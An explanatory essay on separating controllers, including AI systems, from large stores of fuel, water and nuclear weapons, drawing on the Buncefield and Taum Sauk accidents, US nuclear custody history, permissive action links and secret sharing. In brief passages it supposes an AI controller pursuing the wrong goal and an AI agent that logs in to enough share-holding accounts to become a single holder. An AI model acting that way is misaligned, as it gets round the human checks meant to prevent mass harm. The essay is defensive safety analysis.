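# Keeping AI control systems separate from large stockpiles of energy and hazardous material

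## Large stockpiles, their controllers and the single point of failure

Fuel depots, reservoirs, chemical plants, explosives magazines and weapons stores all keep a great deal of energy or hazardous material in one place. A person, relay, computer program or AI system issues the commands that move the contents. Since 1945 armed forces, engineers and regulators have developed ways to stop one wrong command from emptying such a store or setting it off. They have divided custody between organisations, required two people to act together, built coded locks into weapons, cut inventories and installed safety equipment that works separately from the main controls. No single established literature covers the whole question. Nuclear-weapons engineering, chemical process safety and industrial cybersecurity each cover part of it, mostly without reference to AI, so their lessons often apply to AI only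 by analogy.

A stockpile is a store of energy or hazardous material whose sudden release or use would cause mass harm. Its controller is whatever issues the commands that move, release or contain the material. The largest stockpiles are sometimes called "civilization-scale", a term with no agreed threshold. Here it means a store whose release or use could harm a whole country or more, which includes a large nuclear arsenal but excludes nearly every tank farm. Public accident reports mostly concern smaller stores, but they are still the best place to start because investigators examined each part of the chain of control that failed.

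### From the sensor to the valve

The Buncefield tank farm in Hertfordshire, England, had permission to hold 194,000 tonnes of fuel. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing by pipeline into its Tank 912. The gauge that displayed the tank's level in the control room stuck just after three the next morning, but the petrol kept flowing. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major-hazard sites, reports that the gauge's three alarms never sounded because the frozen reading was below all of them. The control room relied on alarms, so the supervisor had no prompt to act. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it also failed. The tank overflowed at 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after six. Fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and more than 40 people were injured, though nobody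 died.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the general form of this chain. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The sensor, controller and actuator together form a control loop.

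A weapons store can have the same chain with a lock at the end. In NIST's description of an ordinary electronic door, a reader sends the data from a badge to a door controller, a server checks it against the list of people with access, and a command to release the lock goes out only if access is approved.

When no command arrives, the store behind the door stays closed, but at the tank the petrol keeps running. Controller failure therefore has to include missing commands as well as wrong ones. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make the same distinction between errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, and errors of commission, where it acts inappropriately. Which kind is more dangerous depends on the store.

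A controller can also contribute to a failure without being broken. Three days after Buncefield, a hilltop reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri overflowed and burst. The reservoir stored energy by holding water that was pumped up when demand for electricity was low and later ran back down through turbines. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, a report for the federal energy regulator, found that the pipes holding the water-level sensors had shifted and lifted the sensors with them, so the displayed level was about four feet too low. The control system shut off the first pump at the programmed reading. An operator shut off the second by hand just before the automatic cut-off, as instructed. Both responded correctly to a false reading, and the whole reservoir, some 5.4 million cubic metres, emptied in about 25 minutes.

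The term "controller failure" covers any command that is wrong for the actual state of the stockpile, whether the cause is a fault, a mistake, an intruder or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. The effect at the pump or valve is the same in each case, although the cause matters a great deal for prevention.

### The levels of an industrial control system, and where AI sits

A plant's control loops are arranged in layers. Engineers commonly sort these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 (the equipment that touches the material) to 5 (the company's business networks). The AI uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The tank-farm column is only an illustration.

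| Level | What it contains | At a tank farm | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, inlet valve | The devices supply data for training models and for finding unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small computer that works one valve | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or unit | Control-room screen and alarms for a group of tanks | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
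| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Delivery schedule, archive of past readings | Predictions of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, contracts, accounts | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of plant data, detection of intruders |

At the end of 2025, the AI near the valves was typically a narrow predictive model, while large language models typically worked in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than the table might suggest, because commands travel down these levels. In the distributed systems that NIST describes, a supervisory computer sends target values to local controllers, which steer the process towards them. A bad target can therefore reach the valve through a local controller that is working correctly. If nothing in between checks its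 commands, an AI system two levels up can do the same damage as one connected directly to the valve.

The usual safeguard between an AI controller and a stockpile is a person, and CISA advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen use "in the loop" only when an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. When the system runs by itself and a person may interrupt, they call the person "on the loop". The supervisor at Buncefield was on the loop at best, because the filling needed no approval to continue. The supervisor also depended on the same gauge as the alarms. A person who sees only what the machine displays adds judgement but not new information, which the control chain at Buncefield lacked.

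### Single points of failure, independence and compartments

For a stockpile, the single point of failure that matters is one part or one decision whose failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The ordinary definition comes from computing. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, an entry in a data-storage trade body's dictionary, defines it as one component or path whose failure "would make the system inoperable". That definition doesn't fit a stockpile, because a tank farm can stop operating with its petrol still safely in the tanks.

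The right safeguard depends on whether the concern is a stoppage or a release. A backup controller that can take over protects against a stoppage. But if the backup can also open the valve on its own, a release becomes more likely, because either controller could open it wrongly. To prevent this, a release should require both controllers to agree. Either controller should still be able to order a shutdown alone.

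This happened at Taum Sauk, where the backup system consisted of two probes near the rim of the reservoir. Originally, the pumps would stop if water touched either probe. In December 2004, a program change required both probes to stay wet for a minute before the pumps would stop. Hendron and colleagues conclude that the probes were too high to prevent the overflow, with the upper one above the lowest stretch of wall. But some of their estimates put the water above the lower probe. If those are right, the original rule might have stopped the last pump sooner, although water would already have been flowing over the lowest part of the wall by then.

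Counting safeguards only helps if they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. For two independent safeguards, the chance that both fail is the product of the two separate chances. The high-level switch at Buncefield had the word "independent" in its name, and in one respect it deserved it, since it did not rely on the gauge. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device, and nobody fitted it. The gauge stuck for some other reason. Yet the COMAH Competent Authority traces both failures back to the same sort of management, under which keeping fuel moving came first and recurring faults got temporary fixes. (Engineers call one cause that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure, and it has an arithmetic of its own.)

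A simpler problem is that a safeguard that stands idle until an emergency can fail months before it is needed without anyone noticing. An overflow at Tank 912 was supposed to require two failures, but by the night of the accident one had already happened, and no one had noticed. Protection depends on how many barriers still work when the wrong command is given, which only testing can establish. Testing went wrong here too, because the lever was left unsecured after the periodic tests.

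A compartment is a part of a stockpile that can be lost without losing the rest. People who store explosives have long separated compartments with empty ground. Paunila and Hoole (2015) call separation distances one of the cheapest and most effective protections against an explosion, and say that proper spacing confines a blast to one location. Under the rules of the ATF, the US bureau that regulates explosives, magazines on the same property should stand apart from each other as well as from houses, railways and roads.

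Steel walls and closed valves separate stored material less well than they appear to. Buncefield kept its fuel in many separate tanks, and a single explosion started a fire that engulfed more than 20 of them. American chemical regulation has two rules for when to count vessels together. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated*, a site's worst-case release is what could escape from a single failed vessel or pipe, and two tanks joined by a closed valve do not count together. But under the agency's *What is the definition of "process"?*, connected vessels count as a single process, and so do separate vessels placed where one release could involve them. The owner has to judge whether two vessels might be in the same accident.

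The worst-case rule makes sense for a ruptured tank but fits a failed controller badly, because a controller may be able to open the valve between two tanks. A boundary protects against a failed controller only if the controller cannot remove it. Open ground and a blanked-off pipe meet this condition, but a valve on the same network as everything else does not.

### How much, and how many failures

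Nearly every safeguard for large stockpiles either limits how much can be released at once or increases the number of independent failures needed to release it. Smaller inventories and wider spacing limit the amount, while the two-person rule, coded locks and separate safety controllers increase the number of failures required.

A store can require many failures before it releases anything and still release a large amount, or the reverse. A village fuel tank with a single worn valve needs only one failure but releases little, while a huge depot behind five good barriers releases everything if all five fail. The danger also depends on more than tonnage. EPA notes that a smaller vessel can be the worst case if its contents are hotter, under higher pressure or nearer the site boundary.

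A limit on the amount stored deserves more trust than a count of barriers, because the limit holds even if everyone has misjudged the odds of an accident. A count of barriers is reliable only if the barriers are independent, and Buncefield shows how easily a site's operators can assume this without checking.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a country keeps ten equal stores, far enough apart that a fire at one cannot reach the next. One controller runs all ten and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that destroys them all. Now suppose each store has its own equally reliable controller, and the controllers fail independently. The chance that all ten stores survive the year is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance of losing at least one is about 9.6%.

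| Yearly outcome | One shared controller | Ten independent controllers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one store lost | 1% | 9.6% |
| Exactly one lost | 0% | 9.1% |
| Two or more lost | 1% | 0.4% |
| All ten lost | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Average number lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Splitting the control does not change the average loss. It replaces a total loss about once a century with a small loss about once a decade.

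Whether splitting control is better depends on how harm grows with the number of stores lost. If ten fires do ten times the harm of one, the two arrangements cause the same harm on average. Ten fires will usually do more than that, because a country can send all its fire crews to one site but not to ten at once, and splitting is then clearly better. But if each store is so large that losing any one would ruin the country, splitting control raises the yearly chance of ruin from 1% to 9.6%. This is the case to worry about for civilization-scale stores. Separate controllers help only once each store is small enough that the country could survive losing it, so how much each store holds has to be decided first.

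The other option is to leave the ten stores together and require a second, independent controller to approve every command that could release the contents. If each controller has a 1% chance of wrongly commanding or approving the same release, the chance of total loss falls to 0.01%, with no rise in small losses. This is by far the cheaper fix, but it leaves the full amount in one place, and the 0.01% figure holds only if the two controllers' errors are independent.

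The example favours splitting in a few ways. Ten controllers need more maintenance than one, and if each got less attention and its yearly risk rose to 2%, the chance of losing at least one store would be about 18%. The ten might also take their targets from one supervisory computer, which would then be a single point of failure. The figure of 1 in 10²⁰ applies only to random accidents. An intruder who has found a way past one controller will try it on the other nine, and NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Ten copies of one AI model with the same flaw would not fail independently either.

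## Nuclear weapons from 1945: divided custody, the two-person rule and coded locks

In the example of the ten stores, the cheaper fix was a second controller that had to approve every release. The United States has tried to apply a similar safeguard to its nuclear weapons since 1946. At first, one organisation held the weapons and another was responsible for using them. When the armed forces found this too slow, the government came to rely on requiring two people to act together and, from the 1960s, on coded locks.

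### Civilian custody and the separate capsule

The first formal transfer of a weapon's nuclear parts took place on 13 July 1945, according to the US Department of Defense's once-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). An army general signed a receipt for the plutonium that Los Alamos scientists had prepared for the first nuclear test.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress took the country's nuclear weapons away from the army and gave them to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC made and kept the weapons, and only the president could order it to hand any over. The armed forces had the bombers, the crews and the war plans, so neither organisation could carry out a nuclear attack alone. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn from officials that the stockpile held only about 13 weapons, none of them assembled.

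The armed services wanted the weapons back. General Kenneth Nichols, who drafted their case in 1948, argued that crews had to know the weapons they would use. He also warned that where "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", confusion may cause somebody to fail to act. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Truman sided with the AEC that July. Nichols still had a point, because divided control makes it more likely that a needed command is never given, although it also makes wrong commands less likely.

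At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had eleven people and the armed forces about 500, and the soldiers did the guarding, inspection and maintenance under AEC supervision. The civilians could not have stopped the soldiers, but if a local commander had moved a weapon on his own authority, someone outside the military chain of command would probably have known.

The weapons' construction provided a stronger barrier. Early bombs came in two parts, a capsule of nuclear material and everything else. In 1950, after the Korean War broke out, Truman let the armed forces store the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the capsules in the United States. One carrier left for the Mediterranean that September with the non-nuclear parts for eleven bombs. Neither a thief nor a mutinous crew could have caused a nuclear explosion with those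 parts until an aircraft brought the capsules across the Atlantic.

### Why the separation ended

The capsules followed within a few years. Truman sent a small number to Guam in 1951. In 1953 President Eisenhower approved enough to match the bomb parts already on ships and at bases where the United States needed no other country's permission. In 1955 he tried to keep custody divided for the most powerful weapons, those above 600 kilotons. The bombs went to military bases and ships, but AEC custodians went with them, and nobody could insert a capsule unless the custodian approved and was present.

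The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that this made their forces less ready. They had some evidence from a practice alert in June 1955, which had exposed serious delays in authorising a transfer and notifying the sites. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved an automatic procedure. Once any of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the AEC's custodians would hand over every finished weapon without a new decision by the president.

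Civilian custodians were also impractical on warships. From late 1956 the AEC appointed the commanding officers of ships and bomber bases as its custodians. On paper the weapons still had two custodians, but on each ship or base the same officer filled both roles, so there was one fewer safeguard than the paperwork showed.

Changes in weapon design removed most of what remained of divided custody. In newer "sealed-pit" weapons the nuclear material stayed inside permanently, so a custodian could hold back only a smaller part, such as an arming plug. Missiles and aircraft now stood loaded with nuclear weapons, ready to leave within minutes. In 1959, the year the stockpile passed 12,000 weapons, Eisenhower gave the armed forces custody of all the weapons at their bases, about 82% of the total. By 1966 the AEC held only about 6%, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed to give those up too,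 which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The last transfer followed in 1967.

The president kept the power to order an attack, although in 1956 Eisenhower had given advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. But the units that held the weapons now had nearly everything they needed to fire them. The main restraints on them were orders, guards and discipline.

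### The "always/never" requirement

According to Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, policymakers after the Second World War wanted the weapons always to work if called upon, but never to detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". In *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook, "always" means on an intended target when the president has authorised it, and "never" covers every other circumstance.

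The two halves correspond to errors of omission and errors of commission, and no arrangement can minimize both. Each further approval makes a wrongful detonation less likely but adds a point where a lawful order can be held up. A tank farm has the same conflict in a milder form, because a needless shutdown means only some missed deliveries, whereas military planners feared that a needless lock could lose them a war. Holding weapons ready to fire in fifteen minutes favors "always", while keeping the capsule on another continent favors "never".

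While custody was divided, a different organisation defended each half of the rule. The AEC could insist on "never" because nobody would blame it if a bomber took off late. After 1959 the armed forces had to weigh both halves themselves for most of the stockpile. However, the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* lists recurring disagreements over the importance of safety among soldiers and among civilians, as well as between the two groups.

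The two-person rule and the coded lock guard against misuse by people. Engineers later guarded against fires, crashes and lightning by building separate barriers, called stronglinks and weaklinks, into the weapon.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule in the US Department of Defense handbook requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have a security clearance, a current certificate from a personnel reliability programme, and knowledge of the task. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action in that task.

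This last condition makes the rule much stricter than simply requiring two signatures. A guard who has a clearance but doesn't understand the maintenance job cannot be the second person for it, because the technician could do something wrong in front of the guard without the guard noticing. The rule covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and it depends on the second person being able to recognise either.

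Two people can conspire to defeat the two-person rule, so officials screen candidates to make it less likely that either member of a pair is unfit. Before an assignment, they investigate the candidate's background, arrange a medical evaluation, and review the personnel file and professional qualifications. They also interview the candidate, who can disclose anything that might affect the decision. A certifying official then decides. Evaluation continues for as long as the person does the work, and anyone who falls below the standard loses the job.

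For missiles, the requirement also covers the launch itself. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, must be enabled with a code before the two-person crew in a launch control centre gives a "launch vote". The crew has the missile and the keys, but the code comes from someone outside the crew who has the authority to launch.

A rule requiring officers to agree may have prevented a Soviet nuclear attack during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required the consent of three senior officers. One of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The requirement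 worked because Arkhipov judged the situation differently from his captain, although they had much the same information.

However, two honest people will often fail together. If a false order looks genuine, both members of a crew will probably obey it, just as the control system and the operator at Taum Sauk both responded correctly to the same false water level. People also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. In Anderson's example, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Five separate checks should have caught the error. If the checks were independent and each had a 1 in 10 chance of missing it, all five would miss it once in 100,000 times.

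The checks were far from independent. The storage handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule, and the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown which warheads were real. The driver called the identification numbers in to a control centre, where nobody looked them up, and the navigator inspected only the wing without the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. For 36 hours nobody knew that the weapons were missing.

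### Token custody in Europe

In the late 1950s the United States began to station nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required the weapons to stay in American possession until then. Military headquarters took this to mean that nobody could obtain a weapon without permission except by force, but did not specify how much force.

For slower weapons, such as short-range missiles, an American custodian could keep the capsule or the arming plug until an authenticated order arrived. Defence officials thought this would take too long for the Thor and Jupiter missiles, so these used two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an allied officer. According to the US Department of Defense history, American custody then "hung by the thin thread" of a single key. In 1960 NATO's supreme commander placed some allied aircraft on fifteen-minute alert with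 complete American bombs aboard. Members of Congress disagreed about when American custody of these bombs ended. One senator thought it ended once the bomb was on the aircraft, while Representative Chet Holifield thought it ended at take-off. The Defense Department held that it did not end at either point.

Holifield led a congressional inspection of the European bases in November and December 1960. The physicist Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, a consultant to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, also saw how weak the custody arrangements were. Burr (2014) recounts that a senior Los Alamos staff member advised an American soldier in West Germany to fire at the nuclear bombs on German aircraft if he ever feared their misuse. The soldier, an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, had said that he would shoot the pilot. A passage that Anderson quotes identifies the adviser as Agnew.

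The inspectors' report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. In it, they accused the Defense Department of ignoring the intent of the law and withholding information from Congress, and they recommended coded locks on all the weapons in NATO Europe. In a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield more bluntly called the arrangement "just a token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebel officers would seize the weapons. Agnew's answer was an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans.

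### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Such a lock is called a permissive action link, or PAL. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what it would take to fit them. Wiesner's reply, which accompanies Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), separated four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to stop a single mentally disturbed person;
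2. to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. to stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

He thought existing measures had at least partly achieved the first aim, and that the fourth would need further development. He wrote that the equipment then available "leaves something to be desired", but he expected it to be decisive against a disturbed individual and a real deterrent to unauthorised use by troops.

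Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. It would cost $2.9 million and be completed in June 1963. The largest covered every weapon assigned to NATO in the European theatre, including those for American forces and for aircraft on carriers. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). He signed the order four months before the Cuban missile crisis began, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

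General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that September that the locks had a use in certain areas, but he opposed hurrying them onto weapons that only Americans held. He argued that an explosion in a nuclear war might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not fire, and that the United States could in effect disarm itself. Holifield, who had pressed for the locks, agreed with him about weapons on American ships. Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris, so both men had reason to worry about communications.

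Wiesner had already answered part of this objection. Any headquarters that could send an order to fire could send the number with it, and commanders could keep the number at any level they liked. If necessary, they could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it had been before the lock. This is a fair reply, but it also shows that the lock's effect depends heavily on who holds the number. If only the highest headquarters knows it, the lock protects strongly against a rebellious colonel, but the number may be unavailable in a war. Giving it to the custodian makes it easier to obtain in a war but weakens that protection.

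### Slow fitting, and the story of the eight zeros

The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks for NATO weapons the highest national priority that March. For Minuteman missiles in the United States, however, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision until a feasibility study was ready. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. Fitting the remaining locks took about two more years and was completed more than a decade after Wiesner's target date.

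The most famous story about the delay comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He said that before 1977 Minuteman crews had to set a panel in the launch control centre to eight zeros before they turned their keys. According to Blair (2015), every crew knew the number. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that when a congressional committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

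Blair had served in the control centres, while the Air Force had the records and a reputation to protect. The public evidence does not show which of them was right. If Blair was right, the code provided no separate authorisation, because everyone who could turn a key already knew it. The same would have been true of any code known to all the crews, not only a string of zeros. The only real barriers would have been the crew's two keys and, where the system required it, the agreement of other crews.

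### What the locks do

The US Department of Defense handbook defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination. With some early mechanical locks, two people could each know half the combination. Later models disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

Some American weapons with PALs, but not all, also have a command disablement system or an active protection system. A command disablement system lets a person disable essential parts without causing an explosion. An active protection system detects an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys them. Both systems make a weapon less certain to work when its use is authorized, in order to prevent unauthorized use.

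Officials claim less for coded locks than popular accounts do. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense safety manual, describes coded devices as a way to "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. It lists them alongside guards, procedures and the removal of critical parts to separate storage, a smaller-scale version of the old capsule arrangement. A version of that arrangement had also survived domestically. As late as January 1969, National Guard units ran more than half of the active air-defence missile sites in the continental United States. Guardsmen were not Defense Department employees and could not have custody of nuclear warheads, so a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug.

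The manual also describes a division of authority for weapons that allied forces would use. NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit, and American commanders send the release order to the American custodians. The custodians hand over the weapon only when valid orders have come through both channels. This arrangement resembles the original division between the AEC and the armed forces more closely than a lock does, because the two orders come from different organisations with different interests.

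Anderson explains that maintenance staff might learn a weapon's code while working on it, so the weapons could not all share one code. From the 1960s, presidents also wanted to be able to release some groups of weapons and not others. Separating possession of the weapons from authority to use them therefore became partly a problem in cryptography, because designers had to turn one central authorisation into many separate codes without letting a technician who knew one code work out the rest.

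### From two keys to shared secrets

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder adopted the principle as one of their design principles, calling it "separation of privilege". They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because the owner can put different people, organisations or programs in charge of each key, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command.

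When a lock needs two keys, losing either one locks everybody out. Adi Shamir took up the general problem in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). He began with eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir showed that each of them could hold a single number instead. George Blakley independently found another method the same year.

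In a k-of-n scheme, n people hold shares of a secret and any k of them can reconstruct it. Take a secret between 0 and 10 that any two of three people should be able to recover. The arithmetic works like a clock with eleven hours, so that 11 counts as 0, 12 as 1, and so on. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives each person the secret plus the multiplier times that person's number:

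- Person 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Person 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 on the clock.
- Person 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5.

The dealer then destroys the multiplier. If persons 1 and 2 meet, they can recover it by subtracting 10 from 2, which gives −8, or 3 on the clock. They then subtract 3 from person 1's share of 10 to get the secret, 7. Any other pair can do the same with slightly different sums. Person 2 alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 2 could come from a secret of 0 and a multiplier of 1, or from a secret of 1 and a multiplier of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, so all remain equally likely, however powerful person 2's computer is.

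The three shares are points on a straight line, and two points determine a line. To require three people, the dealer uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and so on for larger k. Real schemes use very large numbers instead of eleven, so that nobody can feasibly guess the secret.

A scheme using points and lines can also give some people more weight than others. Anderson imagines a British rule that, after a prime minister's death, would let two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals arm a weapon. The dealer can do this by giving the ministers points on a line and the generals points on a plane that contains the line. Anderson says nuclear command helped to inspire this branch of mathematics. In the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike on Washington would leave the arsenal intact but nobody able to release it.

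A k-of-n rule is attractive for a stockpile because it softens the conflict between "always" and "never". Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of wrongly giving up a share when there is no genuine order, and a 5% chance of being out of reach when there is one. The results are as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a wrong release | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
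| Both of two holders | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.1% |

A plain two-person rule adds protection but reduces readiness, since a genuine order fails nearly twice as often as with a single holder. Requiring any two of three holders does better than a single holder in both columns. The gain comes from the spare holder and depends entirely on the holders failing independently. If they all work in one building, a single fire can put all three out of reach, and one convincing forgery can persuade them all.

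Secret sharing is also weaker than the official two-person rule because it doesn't require a second person who understands the task and can spot a wrong act. It requires only enough shares, and a stolen share works as well as one that its owner gives freely. When the shares are combined, the whole secret exists in one place, usually inside a computer, and whoever controls that computer then holds it alone. If the shares are stored in computer accounts, a program or an AI agent that can log in to enough of them is already a single holder, even though the accounts belong to different people.

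## Independent barriers for bombs and fissile material after the accidents of the 1960s

A coded lock or a second officer can stop a person from misusing a nuclear weapon, but neither helps much when the aircraft carrying it catches fire or breaks up. Weaver counts five American nuclear weapon accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the next ten years in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The early accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the capsule of fissile material was still kept separate from the rest of the weapon.

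Sealed-pit weapons removed that protection in the late 1950s, and switches had to replace it. Papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. A briefing officer told Eisenhower the same year that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero".

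### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke apart with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Five of the eight crew members survived, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by one of Sandia's safety engineers. One bomb fell without a parachute and broke up on impact. The other, which nearly detonated, landed under its parachute with little damage.

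The crew was supposed to start arming the bomb deliberately, by pulling a cord in the cockpit to remove a pin. The pin had to move sideways, so a simple fall would not remove it. But *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review which found that the twisting of the aircraft had pulled the pin out. The bomb then went through the same steps as in an attack. The parachute opened, the batteries came on, and the impact produced a firing signal. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal.

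Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. By his count, the break-up and fall had defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, Jones also judged this model of bomb not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told a meeting in 1963 that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion by "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

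In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that all but one switch operated. Both descriptions are accurate, so the issue is how reliable the last switch was. The film mentions some thirty incidents in which a switch of this kind had operated inadvertently. Weaver explains that a short circuit could cause this, as could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. In the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact turned the indicator on the same kind of switch to "armed", but it also broke the electrical contacts needed for a detonation.

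Jones and McNamara were therefore right to treat Goldsboro as a very close call. The Joint Chiefs' four mechanisms were less independent than they had looked. A bomb falling out of a broken aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped by a crew, so a single event defeated three of them.

### Palomares and Thule

In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, on the coast of Spain, killing seven airmen. By Weaver's account, the ordinary explosives in two of the bombs went off on the ground (the National Security Archive says three), and searchers recovered another from the sea in April. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

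Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. Fire and explosions destroyed all four of its bombs and scattered plutonium. Crews shipped out about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The Air Force ended its airborne alert flights the day after the crash.

The safeguards against a nuclear explosion worked in both accidents, but the bombs had no effective safeguard against the scattering of plutonium. Engineers later developed an "insensitive" explosive, which a crash or fire is much less likely to set off, and a fire-resistant shell around the plutonium. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), the public extract of a report for Congress, found that only a quarter of American weapons had the safer explosive. This explosive is heavier for the same energy, so using it on the Trident II submarine missile would have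 meant giving up perhaps a tenth of the range, one of the eight warheads or some explosive power. In 1983 officials kept the ordinary explosive. They thought the safety gain was insignificant because the navy handled these missiles in isolated places.

### Why safety and use control stayed separate

The full version of that report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), defines safety as preventing unintended nuclear detonations and releases of radioactive material. Control means preventing unauthorised use, which is the purpose of permissive action links. A device designed for one purpose may do nothing for the other. Once a crew has entered the right code, a permissive action link no longer blocks a detonation if their aircraft crashes. A switch that can survive a crash may do little to stop a trained crew that has decided to disobey orders.

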